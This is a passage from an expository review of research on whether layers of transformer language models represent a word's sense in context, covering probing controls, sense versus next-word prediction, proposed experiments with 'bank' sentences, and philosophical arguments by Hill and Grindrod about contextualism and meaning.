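|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | no | 7.5 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Layer 0 | yes | 6.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Layer 20 | no | 5.5 | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Layer 20 | yes | 7.8 | 19.8 | 5.9 |

Across passages, layer 20 seems far better than layer 0, with 19.8 points to 7.9. Within one passage, the advantage almost disappears. Layer 20 scores 7.8 points there, but the decoder could get 2.7 of them without any brain activity, because layer-20 states drift over the course of a text and the decoder had each word's position. Brain activity from earlier words added 1.9 points, and activity from the current word added 3.1. With layer 0 and no earlier activity, activity from the current word accounted for all 7.5 points.

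These controls are good evidence that the recordings contain information about individual words, beyond the topic and the position, but they don't show that this information includes a word's meaning in context. The scoring treats every occurrence of the same spelling as the same answer, so confusing a river bank with a savings bank wouldn't lower a decoder's score. A layer-20 state also contains information about earlier words and a partial prediction of the next word. To check whether this other information explains the match, the team could have used the layer-20 state one position earlier as another target.

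Some of the signal may also come from how the words look. The team varied the font, size and colour, but different words still have different letters. Removing four electrodes near visual areas cut the within-passage score by about a third. In the layer-0 version, the target for "corkscrew" was only the embedding of "crew".

Layer 20 may also not be the best layer for word senses, since the same model separated English senses best at layer 6 in the homonym test. Marquardt and colleagues studied one reader, and they selected their decoders on the same data they report, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

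### What a sense probe has to beat

High accuracy on a test of meaning is convincing only if simpler sources of information give lower accuracy. The first source to check is the word without its context. Feng and colleagues trained a small network on the last layer of Sheared-Llama to predict whether a verb describes an action with a natural end point. It was right 82% of the time when the model was given the full sentence, and 75% when the model was given only the verb. Chance is about 50%, so most of the gain over chance comes from the verb, and the rest of the sentence adds only 7 points. A static embedding can't do better than chance on a test that compares uses of the same word.

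The state just before the word is another useful baseline. In "They moored the boat at the bank", a probe may guess the river sense from the state at the second "the". If it does as well there as at "bank", the vector at "bank" may contain only a summary of the preceding text. *CoRe* (2026) acknowledges a related limit of its own test, which uses cue words in image captions to decide, for example, whether "mouse" means the animal or the device. Separating those captions shows that the word's vector has absorbed context, but it may have absorbed only traces of the cue words.

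Shuffling the earlier words can test whether the cue words alone are enough, though it also produces text unlike anything the model normally reads. A gentler version uses two natural sentences with almost the same words:

- She left the boat to cash a cheque at the bank.
- She cashed a cheque and left the boat at the bank.

The first "bank" is financial and the second is probably beside water. Both sentences mention a boat and a cheque, so a layer that separates the two uses must reflect more than which words came before.

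A control task, like the random labels that Li and Subramani gave to word forms, checks whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn labels. For senses, a better control is to shuffle the sense labels among the occurrences of one word. If 60 uses of "bank" are financial and 40 refer to rivers, the shuffled set should still have 60 financial labels and 40 river labels. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used a shuffled-label control when predicting a word's sense from which features contribute to the word's output score. With eight features per sense, accuracy was 80 to 92% in three models, well above the control. This rules out lucky feature selection, but the features could still reflect the topic of the text.

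How a study uses the control can also change which layer looks best. Tikhomirova and Wulff subtracted the control score from the real score, measuring both with R², which can be negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. A layer with a real score of 0.40 and a control score of −0.05 would get 0.45, while a layer with 0.38 and −0.20 would get 0.58. The second layer ranks higher only because its probe did worse on random labels. In their five encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best results by the real score but only 7% after the subtraction. Reporting both scores is safer.

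### What the previous state can predict

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, made the comparison with the previous position more precise. They studied words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb, in six decoders with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For each word they averaged the hidden states over its noun uses and over its verb uses, then split each average into four parts:

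state = overall mean + word effect + class effect + interaction

The word effect is what the verb and noun uses of "walk" share, and the class effect is what all the verbs or all the nouns share. The interaction is what remains, which is specific to "walk" as a verb or as a noun.

Suppose each state is a single number, with 5 for "walk" as a noun, 9 for "walk" as a verb, and 3 for "run" in both uses. The overall mean is 5. The average for "walk" is 7, so its word effect is 2, and the average for verbs is 6, so their class effect is 1. Adding both effects to the mean gives 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

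In the last layer, the interaction made up 10 to 25% of the structure that these effects describe. But nouns and verbs follow different kinds of text, so it might just be information carried over from the previous words. To test this, Houghton and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts each state from the one before it:

hᵢ(l) ≈ W · hᵢ₋₁(l)

They fitted the matrix W on other words, so it could learn how context usually carries over but nothing specific to "walk". They applied W to the states just before "walk" and the other test words, and compared the interaction it predicted with the real one. In the last layer, the prediction accounted for 8 to 21% of the interaction. They attribute the other 79 to 92% to processing at the word itself. Replacing W with a small neural network changed these shares by at most 3 percentage points.

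"Built at the word" may be slightly too strong, because attention at "walk" can fetch information directly from words further back. If the previous state doesn't contain that information, the method counts it as built at "walk". In the models trained on less data, the context share was also higher in earlier layers, reaching 44% a quarter of the way through the layers.

The control also doesn't separate a word's meaning from the model's prediction of the next word. Different words tend to follow "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb, and the model can make that prediction only after reading "walk", so the prediction would count as built at the word too. Houghton and colleagues found that the interaction's share was similar after the unembedding, so at least some of the interaction does affect the model's predictions. They tested grammatical categories, and two noun senses of "bank" may behave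 differently.

### Varying the sense and the next word separately

A better test would vary a word's sense independently of the word likely to follow it. No published study appears to have done this for single words. The design proposed here needs four kinds of sentence, each cut off after "bank".

| | "And" is likely next | "Or" is likely next |
|---|---|---|
| River sense | The flood damaged both the river bank | The flood damaged either the river bank |
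| Financial sense | The fraud damaged both the savings bank | The fraud damaged either the savings bank |

"Both" makes "and" likely, and "either" makes "or" likely, whatever the sense of "bank". The clue to the sense comes before the word, and "bank" is in the same position in all four sentences. The researcher would compare the states at "bank" in each layer.

| Pair | Layer that tracks the sense | Layer that tracks the next word |
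|---|---|---|
| Same sense, different next word | similar | different |
| Different sense, same next word | different | similar |

A layer could also track both. Suppose each state has two entries, m or −m for the sense and p or −p for the next word. The cosine similarities are then

same sense, different next word: (m² − p²) / (m² + p²)

different sense, same next word: (p² − m²) / (m² + p²)

With m = 2 and p = 1, these are 0.6 and −0.6, so the layer seems to track the sense. If p grows to 4 in a later layer while m stays at 2, they become −0.6 and 0.6, and the layer seems to track the next word, even though the entry for the sense hasn't changed.

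The four sentences can reveal this. Averaging the two river states cancels the entry for the next word and leaves (2, 0). The two financial states average to (−2, 0), so the difference between the senses is 4 in both layers, though it halves relative to the length of the vectors. If the later layer had discarded the sense, the difference would be zero. Noise in real data would keep it from being exactly zero, so a researcher could estimate the difference separately from each half of the sentences and take the dot product of the two estimates, as Houghton and colleagues do for their components. Noise that differs between the halves then cancels on average.

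The next-word predictions have to match across the whole vocabulary, not just on "and", so the researcher should measure the KL divergence between them and keep only close matches.

The sentences that use "bank" in the same sense also share more words, which could make their states similar for reasons unrelated to "bank". One check is to replace "bank" with a word like "office", which means much the same after "river" and after "savings". If the states at "office" differ just as much, the layer's states probably reflect the surrounding text. A full study would also need many ambiguous words and more varied sentences.

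The closest published experiment is probably the patching test in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, but its sentence pairs differed in both sense and prediction. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two sentences with different meanings but the same likely next word. One is about a company merger and the other about surgery, and both end with "was done". The researchers suggest that the states just before "done" may be close together, but they use the pair only as an illustration.

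The same sentences could show whether the model uses the sense of "bank" for anything beyond predicting the next word. Copying the state at "bank" from the "fraud … both" sentence into the "flood … both" sentence should leave "and" as the likely next word. If the copy changed what the model generated after "and", the state at "bank" must have supplied something besides the next word. No change would be hard to interpret, because the model can still attend to "flood" and "river" directly.

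### Models adapted to produce embeddings

Developers often retrain decoders to produce better vectors for search and text comparison. The table shows the Word-in-Context accuracy (%) of the Llama versions Feng and colleagues compared, when the classifier's only input is cosine similarity.

| Version | Sheared-Llama | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 53.6 |
| Two-way attention, trained to restore masked tokens | 51.8 | 58.2 |
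| The same, with contrastive training on unlabelled text | 62.9 | 60.0 |
| The same, with contrastive training on labelled pairs | 65.0 | 61.8 |

The test had only 280 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Feng and colleagues write that Sheared-Llama beat both sizes of BERT after contrastive training, but in their detailed results BERT-large scored higher, at 67.9%.

When clues to a word's sense come later in the text, the original vector at that word cannot contain them, so the adapted model must add that information rather than just make it easier to read. In sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge", Feng and colleagues used the vector at the first word to predict whether the object was a living thing. Their accuracy was 54% with the original Sheared-Llama, close to chance, and 85% with two-way attention.

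*Causal2Vec* (2025) keeps the causal mask, but as evidence it has the same problem. A small BERT-style model first encodes the whole text as one vector, which goes in front of the text's tokens. Every position can then draw on information about later words. If the resulting vectors separate the senses of "bank" better, the improvement may come from the small model.

Methods that leave the model unchanged are better evidence about the original vectors. Zhang and colleagues averaged attention's value vectors over all the tokens of a text and several layers. This did better on average across 14 text-comparison tasks than the other methods they tested that need neither training nor a prompt, including averages of hidden states. The model computes the value vectors from the hidden states alone, so the hidden states already contained the information, although simple averages of them made it harder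 to use. But these tasks compare whole texts, so the result may not extend to the senses of one word.

A fairer test for word senses would be to freeze the original model and train only a single matrix on its hidden states, using the same contrastive examples. If the matrix separated the senses as well as the fully adapted model does, the senses would already have been linearly readable from the original states. If it did worse, the adaptation may have taught the model to compute something new, or the original states may have contained the senses in a form that one matrix can't extract.

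## Do these vectors count as the meaning of a word in context?

Even if a layer of a decoder separated the two senses of "bank" whatever word came next, it would be unclear whether the hidden state is the meaning of "bank" in a given sentence or contains that meaning among other things. The answer depends partly on what a meaning is, which philosophers and linguists dispute. Two authors have connected the transformer architecture to particular views of meaning.

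### Typical meaning and meaning in context

*Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (Hill, 2024) starts from the fact that transformers process language more successfully than the alternatives, including systems built on symbolic rules. It then matches parts of the architecture to ideas from linguistics, pairing the static embedding with a word's prototypical meaning and the states after at least one attention layer with its meaning in context.

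Hill concludes that the success of transformers is circumstantial evidence for the linguistic theories they resemble. He favours Cognitive Linguistics and Construction Grammar, which treat grammar and meaning as patterns that speakers learn from use. But transformers may have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with how words get their meanings. For example, they process all positions of a training text in parallel, which made much larger models practical.

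### Contextualism and polysemy

Grindrod (2026) makes a more detailed argument in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*. Contextualism is the view that context can affect what any word contributes to what a speaker says, not just words like "I" and "here", which always need a context. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" may be true when a decorator says it and false when a botanist does.

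Philosophers distinguish saturation, where context fills a gap that a word leaves open, as with "I", from modulation, where context changes a meaning that was already complete. Radical contextualists hold that a word's fixed meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what someone says. Their opponents, the semantic minimalists, hold that fixed word meanings give each sentence a literal meaning, even if speakers often communicate something else.

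Grindrod assumes that language models successfully interpret sentences by assigning each word a contextual vector. Attention can change a word's vector in any way that training favours, even if nothing in the static embedding requires the change, so he classes such changes as modulation. Since attention alters practically every vector, he concludes that "modulation will effectively always occur". He also argues that static embeddings are meanings in the same format as the contextual vectors. If so, transformers would combine the minimalists' fixed word meanings with nearly as much sensitivity to context as radical contextualists propose.

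There is fairly good evidence that static embeddings contain information about meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "cow". In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa, another encoder, into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word pieces, and judged that 67 of the remaining 126 clearly grouped words by meaning, such as clothing, family relations or smells. This counts against "meaning eliminativism" as a description of the model, since that view holds that words have no stored meaning and that a listener works out each use from memory and general knowledge.

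Grindrod also discusses polysemy, where one word has several related senses. "Book", for example, can mean a physical object or the story it contains. Some theorists think that such a word has one core meaning, which context modifies. Others think that its possible meanings fill a continuous region of a space. Grindrod argues that transformers combine the two ideas, with the static embedding as the core and the contextual vectors spread over a region around it.

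Grindrod finds it counterintuitive that the same arrangement applies to homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated. The neighbours of "rock" in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". This is a problem for Hill too. His description fits "horse" much better than "rock", because a point between geology and music isn't a typical meaning of "rock".

### From a changed vector to a changed meaning

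Attention makes a word's vector vary with context, but the variation doesn't have to concern the word's meaning. Grindrod points out that the vectors for "birds" and "fly" differ between "Birds fly" and "London is the capital of England. Birds fly". He uses this to show that the vectors for a sentence contain more than the sentence's meaning. The vector for each word likewise contains more than the word's meaning.

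Contextualists use "modulation" to mean a change in what a word contributes to what is said. The mention of London doesn't modulate "birds", because the word contributes the same thing in both texts. The architecture makes a change in its vector almost certain, but that change may be due to the topic, the word's position in the text or the words likely to follow, rather than modulation.

The argument about polysemy has the same gap. The vectors of a word with only one sense also spread over a region. In GPT-2, the vectors for "the" were among those that varied most, so if spread measured polysemy, "the" would be one of the most polysemous words in English.

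A word's meaning can also change while its vector stays the same. Grindrod illustrates contextualism with the sentence "Stokes is ready", since Stokes may be ready for a party but not for parenthood. In a decoder, "ready" has the same hidden states in "Stokes is ready for the party" and "Stokes is ready to become a father", because the sentences differ only after that word. Grindrod deliberately sets aside the distinction between encoders and decoders, but it matters here. The painted leaves are a harder case, because if the decorator and the botanist say the same words and only their purposes differ, the text contains no clue to the difference, and no model that reads only the text could assign different vectors.

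In a later paper, Grindrod accepts that the vectors are mixed. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, writes that semantic properties "must be disentangled from other linguistic and worldly properties". His example is the word "growing" in the phrase "Whenever I find myself growing grim", from *Moby-Dick*. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active features, had found four noticeable ones at this word in a very small transformer:

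| Label given by researchers | Activation, % of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" or "grown" | 45 |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 |
| Word endings with "-ing" | 12 |
| Verbs related to the body | 8 |

The first feature, and perhaps the last, concerns what "growing" means here. The "-ing" feature tracks the word's form. The remaining feature is labelled as a prediction, although Grindrod thinks it also responds to first-person verbs about the passage of time. He chose this example because it was unusually clean. Most words have more active features, some of which are hard to interpret as part of the meaning.

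Grindrod's starting assumption, that models interpret sentences successfully, can also be challenged. The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)*, a reply to a different paper of his, argues that good output is not enough to show that a model's internal vectors represent meaning. That is a fair objection to arguing from success alone. But the homonym tests examined the vectors directly and found that uses with the same sense lie closer together than uses with different senses. The post's more sceptical conclusion, that the vectors probably represent no meanings, doesn't explain this result.

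Grindrod also suggests a weaker position, that language models could serve as scientific models of a system that interprets language, even if they don't interpret anything themselves. They could then show how communication is possible when so much of it is context-sensitive. This still requires some part of the transformer to correspond to a word's modulated meaning. If the hidden state also contains a forecast of upcoming text and traces of the topic, the correspondence is only partial.

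### Which layers the two claims need

Hill's description covers every state after the first attention layer, which is too broad for a decoder. The state after one layer contains only crude information about the context, and the last state affects only the next-token prediction. Hill says that the sentence vectors of SkipThought, an older system trained to predict the next sentence, may be "too contextual". The same criticism could apply to a decoder's last hidden state.

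Grindrod places the interpretation in the output of the attention procedure, which suggests the last layer. His argument doesn't depend on that choice, because attention can change the vectors in any way from the first layer on. But including the last layer seems to weaken his premise that static and contextual vectors are the same type of object because they have the same number of entries. The last hidden state also has that number of entries, even though it is used to predict the next token. All states in the residual stream must have the same length, so equal length is little evidence of what they contain.

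Both claims still hold if we limit them to early and middle layers. The limit may even help the argument of Grindrod, who assumes that a model first interprets a sentence and then uses the interpretation to perform its task. A state that many later layers can still read fits the role of such an interpretation better than the final layer's state does.

The drawback is that the claims no longer follow from the architecture. The best layer in the homonym test varied between models and even between languages, so researchers have to find the right layers by measurement. Social scientists who use contextual vectors to measure meaning also have to choose a layer and justify the choice, as Plisiecki (2026) points out in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*. If they choose a layer because it separates senses well, that separation can serve as independent evidence for Hill or Grindrod only if it also holds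 for words that weren't used to choose the layer.

### Meaning as expected continuation

The best reply to the criticism that these vectors encode predictions rather than meaning is that prediction may be part of meaning. The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, ties a word's meaning to the contexts in which it occurs, and people often sum up Wittgenstein's later view as "meaning is use". On such views, understanding "bank" in "the river bank" includes expecting "flooded" more than "lent". A vector that turns into a prediction would then still represent part of the word's meaning.

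Hill has his own grounds for this reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), which argues that meaning arises from conceptual role, the relations between a system's internal states. Grindrod's later paper defends a similar view, holism, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, not on its location in any one space. On this view, two spaces represent a word similarly to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both.

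Holism suggests comparing layers by a word's neighbours. In an early layer, the neighbours of "bank" in the river sense might be uses of "shore" and "beach". If its neighbours in a late layer were unrelated words that are likely to be followed by "was", its relations to other words would have changed, and so would the meaning that the layer represents.

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turned the use-based idea into a definition. They define the meaning of a text s, for a given model, as the scores that the model gives to all possible continuations. For a continuation t with the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the score is

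M(t | s) = [P(a₁ | s) · P(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · P(aₘ | s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)]^(1/m)

The score M(t | u) is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a continuation t after the text u. The distance between two texts u and v is the average of |log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)| over continuations sampled equally from both. Suppose that after "The river bank", a model gives the two tokens of "flooded again" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, for a score of 0.2. After "The savings bank", the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.4, for a score of 0.02. This continuation then contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the average.

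They sampled 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each text and compared the distances with people's ratings of how similar the two sentences in a pair are. The table gives the rank correlation with the ratings, averaged over seven sets of sentences and multiplied by 100.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, probabilities of the next token only | 22.4 |
| Falcon-7B, sampled continuations | 65.7 |
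| GPT-2, sampled continuations | 49.3 |
| BERT with contrastive training | 76.3 |

Liu, Trager and colleagues call the next-token version a "very incomplete semantic representation", because words like "The" are often the likeliest continuation whatever the text means. They compared texts by cosine similarity for the next-token version, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. But the gap is 43 points, so continuations several words long probably carry much more information about meaning than the next token does.

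Expected continuations can reflect meaning well, which supports the use-based reply. But the last hidden state at "bank" directly determines only the first token of each continuation. To produce the rest, the model also uses the earlier layers' states at "bank" and computes new states at later positions. So a use theorist has little reason to identify the meaning of "bank" with its last hidden state.

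The definition also applies to everything the model has read so far, and not to the single word "bank". For single words, Liu, Trager and colleagues use a second definition, which scores a word u by how well it fits between every possible preceding text s and following text t:

M̄ᵤ(s, t) = M(s u t)

With this definition, they correctly picked the more general of two related words, such as "animal" and "dog", 13 to 18 percentage points more often than by guessing. But the definition covers every context in which a word could appear, so it describes "bank" in general, much as a static embedding does. Neither definition isolates what "bank" means in a particular sentence.

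Some researchers reject the starting point. In the abstract of *What ever happened to meaning?*, Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute arguments from distributional semantics and stress formal theories of how sentence meanings are composed. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) accepts language models as tools but thinks that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. Both papers reply to an article by Futrell and Mahowald. There seems to be no published reply to Hill's paper or to Grindrod's paper on contextualism. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the milder complaint that distributional semantics equates a word's meaning with its distribution but hardly explains the philosophical consequences.

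### Where prediction and meaning come apart

Two senses of "bank" can lead to the same next word, such as "was". This counts against equating meaning with the next-token prediction. It doesn't count against defining meaning by longer continuations, because those can still differ after "was".

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied an artificial case with the same structure. Their data came from a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows where a group starts and has seen only its first bit has no idea what the second will be. But the first bit helps determine the third, so a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 call for the same next-token prediction and different expectations after that.

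They trained a transformer on this data and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the state of the process after each sequence. Then they fitted a linear map from the model's hidden states to those beliefs. Distances between the mapped states closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So next-token training can lead a model to keep distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

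However, the map could recover the full arrangement only from the states of all layers joined together, not from the last layer alone, where the model can merge situations that lead to the same next-token prediction. If language models treat word senses similarly, a sense that matters only later in the sentence could be hard to read from the last layer's hidden state at that word. This result is only weak evidence for that, because it comes from a small transformer trained on random bits.

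The opposite case, where one sense has many continuations, is harder for the use theorist. "Yesterday the river bank" might continue with "collapsed" and "Tomorrow the river bank" with "will". After "Translate into French: the river bank", the likely continuation is in French. "Bank" has the same sense in all three texts, but the continuations differ however long a continuation we consider. If the meaning of "bank" were the expected continuation, it would have three meanings in these texts.

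A use theorist can answer that only some of these expectations belong to "bank", and that the rest belong to "yesterday" or to the instruction to translate. This is plausible, but it requires a way to divide the expectations between the words. A researcher could replace only "bank" with "bridge" and see how the continuations change. The change is due to the word, though the continuations will still be in French in one text and in English in another. So even on a use-based view, a researcher has to separate the word's contribution from the other expectations, just as they would with a hidden state.

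### Does the meaning have to be at the word?

Hill and Grindrod both look for a word's contextual meaning in the vectors at that word's position. But in "the bank of the river", a decoder can represent the river sense of "bank" with confidence only from "river" onwards, and when Llama 2 was given repeated text, a word's sense was readable one position before the word.

A word's meaning may also be spread across layers, as the distinctions between random bits were. Liu, Trager and colleagues take this view of decoders in general, writing that the representation of a text is distributed across layers and attention heads. This fits how later positions use a word. Attention at each layer reads the keys and values from that same layer, so the model never has to gather everything it has computed about "bank" into one vector.

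This makes the claim that a decoder represents what "bank" means in context easier to defend but less informative. The states at all layers and positions determine everything the model does with the text, so they would include the sense of "bank" if the model uses it anywhere. To be informative, the claim has to name a smaller set of states, such as layers 5 to 10 at "bank" and the two words after it. Researchers could then test whether those states change with the sense when the sense and the next word vary independently.
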